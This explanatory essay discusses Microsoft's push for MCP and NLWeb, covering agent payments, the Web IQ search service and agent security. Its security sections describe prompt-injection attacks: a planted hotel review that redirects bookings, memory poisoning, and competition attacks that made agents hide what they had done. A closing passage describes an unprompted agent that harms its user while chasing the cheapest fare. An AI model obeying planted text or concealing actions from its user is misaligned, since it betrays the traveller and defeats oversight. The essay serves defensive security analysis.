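Thompson said widespread adoption of MCP and NLWeb "sounds excellent", but he thought Microsoft had left out the most important part, payment. He wanted the protocol itself to include payments in stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value, usually one US dollar. He also wanted AI companies to run an auction that pays sources according to how often the companies' AI answers cite them.

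Tiny payments for articles have repeatedly failed, and Thompson explained why agents might change that. Card fees are too high for a payment of a fraction of a cent, but stablecoins can be divided as finely as needed and cost little or nothing to send. People also tire of deciding whether each article is worth paying for, while an agent can make thousands of such decisions. Online advertising software already does something similar when it auctions the space on a page while the page loads.

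All of that makes payment possible but doesn't give anyone a reason to pay. In an advertising auction, advertisers bid because they expect to sell something. The AI companies in Thompson's marketplace would pay because they need people to keep writing things worth citing, but each company benefits from new writing whoever pays for it, so each would rather its competitors paid. Payment by citation would also encourage people to write for citations, much as they now write for search rankings. Thompson called his marketplace "possible — not probable".

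Some systems for agent payments now exist. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, introduced x402 in May 2025, the same month as Scott's keynote. A server answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent pays in stablecoins and repeats the request with proof of payment. OpenAI and Stripe followed with the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets an agent buy from a shop, and Google with the Agent Payments Protocol, which records what a person has authorised an agent to buy. The last two are mainly for shopping, and only x402 comes close to charging an agent for reading an article. Payments have not become part of MCP's core in the way Thompson wanted. The milestones that Soria Parra and Delimarsky list for its second year include interactive apps and sign-in controls for companies, but no payment system.

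Microsoft has built commercial services instead. In February 2026 it announced a Publisher Content Marketplace, where publishers set licensing terms for their work and AI companies pay based on use. Axios' *Microsoft wants to build the infrastructure behind the AI internet* (2026) reported in April that Microsoft was also adding tools to show publishers how AI systems crawl and surface their content. Its Copilot Checkout would reach more than half a million merchants through Shopify's catalogue. Microsoft planned to charge a technology fee for access to its services but take no cut of transactions.

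This is a more serious answer to Patel than anything Scott offered in 2025, at least for publishers whose work AI companies want to license. It also puts Microsoft between the people who make things and the people who want them, a position where Scott had said companies often add little.

The sums involved may be small. Suppose an advertising-funded site earns $10 from every thousand visits, or one cent a visit. Baeke tested Web IQ, Microsoft's search service for agents, and paid 0.7 cents for a search that returned ten results (*Web search for your agents with Microsoft Web IQ*, 2026). If a person doing the same search would have visited one of those sites, that site would lose a cent, and the fee wouldn't replace it even if Microsoft passed on the full amount. An agent may search many times where a person would search once, which would generate more fees, but the other nine sites might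 reasonably want a share too.

### One index, or a question to every site

Patel had hoped that big central indexes would become unnecessary if sites had their own good search. Those indexes cost so much to build and update that very few companies have one, and new search companies could compete more easily if they didn't need one. Scott didn't promise that this would happen, and he preferred to describe the project "a little bit less as search". When Patel asked whether big general search would beat specialised search again, Scott said users would largely decide.

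A year later Microsoft launched Web IQ, which takes the opposite approach. Tech Times' *Azure HorizonDB Enters Public Preview* (2026) describes it as rebuilt from Bing and already powering Copilot and ChatGPT. An agent sends it a question, gets back ranked passages with their sources, and uses its own model to write an answer from them. Microsoft's *What's new with Web IQ* (2026) announced in November that the service was open to all Azure customers at lower prices. A new mode, Auto, searches web pages, news, images, videos, local information and weather with a single question. Its advanced version checks whether it has found enough, rewrites the query to fill the gaps, and searches again. Developers can also add material from a catalogue of premium publishers.

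Like Patel's idea, Auto sends a single question to many sources, but the question goes to Microsoft first, and Microsoft's software queries the sources. This is much more practical than querying a million websites. Baeke's search took 318 milliseconds, and the agent with a single shared index also did best in the experiment with four simulated shops. Microsoft is now extending the approach to shopping, with a private preview covering more than 40 billion product offers.

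Sites' own interfaces are still useful, because a hotel has more reliable information than any index about whether a room is free tonight, and only the hotel can take the booking. An agent might find the hotel through Web IQ and then reserve a room through MCP, but Microsoft's ranking would still influence which hotels the agent considers.

Web IQ also has its own MCP server, so any agent that supports the open protocol can connect to it if someone pays Microsoft. The protocol is open, but Microsoft controls access to the index, as its commercial interests would lead one to expect. Microsoft used to sell access to Bing's results through search APIs that worked with any code, but it retired them in August 2025, three months after Scott's keynote. Baeke, who had used them to give agents current information, disliked the replacements because they worked only with agents built on Microsoft's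 Foundry platform. Web IQ again works with any model and any software, but developers in Baeke's position had to wait until Microsoft decided to offer it.

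## The risks of agents that act for people, and Scott's answer

An agent that books a trip may need access to a calendar, payment details and email, and it also reads text that strangers have written. Dan Shipper raised this danger with Scott in an interview for Every on keynote day. He said he was hearing that MCP's security model needed a lot of work, and pointed out that MCP had nothing like the web's same-origin policy.

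### What browsers do and MCP doesn't

Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which prevents code from one origin from reading another origin's data. An origin is roughly one website (strictly, a combination of protocol, host name and port). If a traveller is signed in to a bank in one tab and has a dubious travel blog open in another, the blog's code can run but can't read the bank balance. The traveller doesn't have to decide anything.

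MCP's separate clients partly isolate services from one another, but one model reads the results from all the servers. If text from a hotel's server causes the model to include calendar details in its next call to the hotel, the basic exchange doesn't prevent the host from sending them. The US National Security Agency warned in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that shared context can leak or blend information in this way.

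*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) tested agents connected to up to five MCP servers, one of which an attacker controlled. The attacks succeeded 47.8 percent of the time with one server and 78.3 percent with five. Telling the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation only reduced the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3 to 47.2 percent, while a modified protocol, AttestMCP, reduced it to 8.7 percent. Success rates vary a lot between models, so the increase with each added server is more informative than the rates themselves. That increase is a difficulty for Scott's case, because he wanted agents to connect to as much as possible.

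MCP can't simply copy the browser's rule. A bank and a travel blog don't need to share data, but an agent booking a trip has to take dates from a calendar and give them to a hotel, so someone has to decide which transfers are acceptable. Microsoft's Edge browser now applies something like the old rule to WebMCP. According to Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026), an agent hosted in a webpage, such as a chat widget, can by default use only the tools of its own origin. That suits a hotel's chat widget, but an agent that compares hotels has to work across many origins.

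### Identity, permission and approval

"I don't know that I know what exactly the right security model is," Scott replied. He thought MCP was so simple that the community could settle on one fairly easily. He then described what Microsoft wanted, which he called "relatively straightforward", though not easy:

1. The agent has an identity, so a system can tell which agent is calling and on whose behalf.
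2. The agent asks the systems it will have to use which entitlements the task requires.
3. It asks the person who delegated the task for those permissions, and the person says yes or no.
4. The systems' administrators decide whether to allow it.

That same day, Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID, then in preview, which automatically gave agents built in two of its products an identity in Entra, the company's directory service. This helps an employer keep track of its own agents. It does less for a small hotel outside that directory, which has to decide whether to deal with an agent it knows nothing about.

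The MCP authorization specification, which Microsoft helped update, covers most of the next two steps. It relies on OAuth, the standard that lets someone give an app access to an online calendar without sharing their password. In Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the client first calls a server without permission. The server rejects the call and specifies which permissions it needs, such as reading files. The person approves them in a browser, and the client receives an access token, a credential that it attaches to later requests. If the agent then tries to change a file it only has permission to read, the server rejects the request and specifies the extra permission needed.

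Each server must reject tokens issued for any other server, so a hotel can't use the token it receives to open the traveller's calendar. This rule is the closest thing MCP has to the same-origin policy, but it only protects credentials. It doesn't control what the model repeats from one service to another.

Scott's version was also more ambitious than the specification. He imagined an agent that works out all the permissions it needs and asks for them once, whereas under the specification each server asks for permission when the agent calls it. A traveller who leaves an agent to do a long task may return to find it still waiting for approval of the second request.

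An extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization became stable in 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) explains that an administrator approves a connection once, and employees get access through their existing groups. This is convenient, but it removes part of Scott's third step, because employees no longer approve each connection.

Scott's four steps don't address whether the agent should trust the server. The registry service that Microsoft designed could help with that. The project's official registry later launched in preview.

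### Microsoft's own list of threats

On the day of the keynote, Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) listed eight threats that Windows would have to deal with. Two were about access: servers handled authentication inconsistently, and agents running with all of a user's privileges could expose credentials. Four were about the servers: some offered dangerous tools, many had received little security review, public registries could spread malware, and badly checked inputs could let an attacker run commands. The seventh was a lack of containment, which would let one compromised agent affect everything on the machine. The eighth was prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions planted in text it reads.

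Microsoft planned four controls:

- A Windows proxy would carry all traffic between clients and servers, enforce policies and keep a record.
- Users would approve each pairing of an application and a tool.
- A Windows registry would list only servers that met certain requirements, including signed code and tool definitions that couldn't change while the server was running.
- Isolation would limit what a compromised server could reach.

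These are sensible answers to the threats involving access, servers and containment. They mostly limit the damage from prompt injection, though, and don't stop an agent from following instructions planted in the text it reads. Microsoft planned to add more direct defences later, such as isolating prompts and checking them with a second model.

### The state of authorization in 2026

Scott was right that people could add security to MCP after the fact. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how the rules developed. The first version, in November 2024, didn't require remote servers to authenticate anyone. OAuth was added in March 2025, and a rule against accepting another server's tokens in June. Under the July 2026 revision, according to its release-candidate notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), clients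 must also check where a sign-in response came from, and a server can prompt a user only while handling a request from that user's client.

Authorization is still optional, however. That is reasonable for a server that publishes weather forecasts, but operators of more sensitive servers can leave it out too. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote servers, 40.55 percent of which offered their tools without authentication. Most of the unprotected servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. But one let anyone who connected search more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

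The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The sample probably leaned towards weaker servers, because it left out 316 behind strict company access controls. Even so, this is a poor record, and many of the flaws could expose private information or let an attacker take over an account.

The most common flaws, found in 96.6 percent of the tested servers, were in the automatic registration of unfamiliar clients. This is a drawback of the openness Scott wanted. A closed platform can approve every client in advance, but a small hotel can't register every agent that might try to book a room. The July 2026 specification discourages automatic registration in favor of a method in which a client identifies itself by a web address where its details are published. Servers benefit only once their operators adopt the change.

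### A hotel review with instructions in it

An agent can be tricked even when its identity and permissions work as intended. Suppose a traveller's agent has permission to read reviews and book hotels. It reads a review of Hotel A that tells AI agents all bookings must now go to Hotel B. The model receives both the traveller's request and the review as text, so it may mistake the reviewer's instruction for one it should follow. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it.

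How much permissions help depends on what the planted text asks for:

| Planted instruction | Do permissions prevent the harm? |
|---|---|
| Forward the traveller's email | Yes, because the agent has no access to email |
| Transfer money from the traveller's bank | Yes, because the agent has no access to the bank |
| Book an expensive, non-refundable suite | Only if the permission sets a price limit or requires free cancellation |
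| Book Hotel B at an ordinary price | No, because booking hotels is the agent's job |
| Tell the traveller that Hotel A has bedbugs | No, because this requires no special access |

Permissions offer a lot of protection. They stop an agent that reads a malicious hotel review from giving away access to the traveller's email account. But they can't ensure that the agent books the hotel the traveller would have preferred, because the traveller has delegated that choice to it.

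Asking the traveller to confirm before payment helps if they notice something wrong. They may not, because "Book Hotel B for three nights?" looks normal and they used an agent to avoid reading the reviews.

Companies have an obvious motive to try this. Microsoft has seen many real attempts at what it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". A link opens an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, which is meant to plant a lasting recommendation in the assistant's memory. Scott wanted agents to have better memory, but that would also let a planted preference for Hotel B last beyond one trip.

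### How often the attacks work

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that provides the most useful measurement for the hotel example. Participants attacked 13 models by planting text in material that an agent would read, including reviews. The harmful act was always related to the agent's task. In one scenario, attackers had to make an agent checking for urgent email mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In nearly all the scenarios, they also had to make the agent's final reply conceal what had happened.

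The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents calling tools, as they do through MCP, were more vulnerable (4.8 percent) than agents operating a computer (3.1 percent) or writing code (2.5 percent).

Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to cause, so a real reviewer would have a harder time. But the low rates can also understate the risk, because they partly measure how hard it is to find an attack that works. When the researchers repeated attacks that had worked on Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again on the same model at least half the time. A dishonest hotel owner could test attacks privately, then post one that works where thousands of agents will read it.

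Newer models resist attacks much better, at least in browsers. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried handwritten attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in 140 multi-step browser tests, and none succeeded. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, the security firm that hosted the competition, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8.

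This progress is uneven. Saban found that attacks on the two models that had resisted every browser attack succeeded up to 100 percent of the time when the instructions were planted in a coding agent's skills, which are reusable instructions the agent loads. Developers seem to have hardened the models most against the kinds of attack that attackers had worked on most. In October, *INFUSE* (2026) reported that attacks compromised agents in an average of 19.6 percent of runs across a range of models, including older and smaller ones. A traveller using one of the best models in a browser is now fairly safe, but one using a cheap agent connected to a dozen MCP servers may not be.

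The review can be profitable even if only a small share of agents follow its instructions, because posting it costs almost nothing. If 100,000 agents read it and one in a thousand obeys, Hotel B gets 100 bookings.

Dziemian and colleagues recommend designing systems so that untrusted text can't control what an agent does. For example, a model with no tools could read the reviews and give each hotel a score out of ten, and the part of the agent that makes bookings would see only the scores. A planted review could still raise Hotel B's score, but any instructions in it wouldn't reach the part that makes bookings. The agent's developer has to build this separation, so a good protocol isn't enough.

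### Is openness against security a false choice?

Scott argued that the choice between openness and security might be a "false dichotomy", mainly because AI could help protect people in open systems. While getting ready to go on stage that morning, he had received a flurry of emails because somebody was changing the two-factor authentication on his wife's account, for which he was the backup contact. He texted her instead of emailing, since an intruder might have been reading her email, and she confirmed that she was making the changes. Scott imagined an agent that could watch several channels, notice something odd and check it in the same way.

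Such an agent could be useful, and texting instead of emailing was a good precaution. But it would need access to a lot of private information and would read messages that attackers can write, so it could follow planted instructions too. It would be safer if it could only raise alarms and not change accounts. Frequent false alarms like Scott's might also lead people to ignore it. A closed platform could offer the same protection, so the idea does little to show that open systems can match closed ones.

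The case for closed platforms is strong when the threat is a bad app or server. One owner can verify developers, inspect their software, remove it from every device and send out a fix, so users don't have to judge the software themselves. Microsoft would have several of these powers under its plan for Windows, which combines an open protocol with a list of approved servers. That combination supports Scott's view that there is a middle way. But developers would need Microsoft's approval to appear on the list, and Scott had told Shipper that he was most excited about building things without anyone's permission.

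A closed platform helps less with the hotel review. Apple can inspect a travel app before it enters the App Store, but it can't inspect every review the app later displays. To remove the problem, Apple would have to restrict what agents read as well as which apps they use.

A flaw in NLWeb gave both sides some evidence. Researchers Aonan Guan and Lei Wang examined its public code and found that a remote user could read private files on a site's server, including the keys sites use for paid AI models. The flaw was a familiar kind of web vulnerability and did not involve fooling a model. They reported it on 28 May 2025, nine days after NLWeb's launch. ITPro's *Microsoft patched a critical vulnerability in its NLWeb AI search tool* (2025) dates the repair to 30 June, while The Verge's *Microsoft's plan to fix the web with AI* gives 1 July. Guan published the details on 6 August, according to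 MobileSyrup.

Because the code was open, outsiders could find the mistake quickly. But distributing the repair was harder than it would have been for a closed service, whose owner could have repaired every copy at once. Microsoft told The Verge that none of its products used the affected code and that customers using the repository were "automatically protected". Guan disagreed, because sites running their own copies had to install the new version themselves. Microsoft also declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which would have alerted more of these sites.

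### What the security discussion left out

Scott's answers to Shipper were mostly about access. He didn't discuss other risks, such as liability, but the interview was short, so we can't infer what he thinks about them. If a planted review leads to a non-refundable booking, the loss might fall on the traveller, the agent's maker, the review site or Hotel B. Signed requests and good records would help establish what happened, but not who should pay.

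Overseeing agents is also difficult, especially on the long tasks that Scott forecast. An agent might make dozens of calls before it hands the work back, and Dziemian and colleagues point out that the logs are often too long and complicated for people to check effectively. Someone who reads only the final summary could miss a manipulation that the summary conceals. Scott did discuss the need for oversight in his 2026 talk.

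An agent can also do harm when nobody attacks it. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) lists agents that become "unintentional adversaries" as one of three kinds of adversary. An agent asked to find the cheapest trip might choose a flight that lands at three in the morning, or move an important meeting to get a lower fare. If the traveller had given it permission to book flights and edit the calendar, it would pass every check in Scott's proposal.
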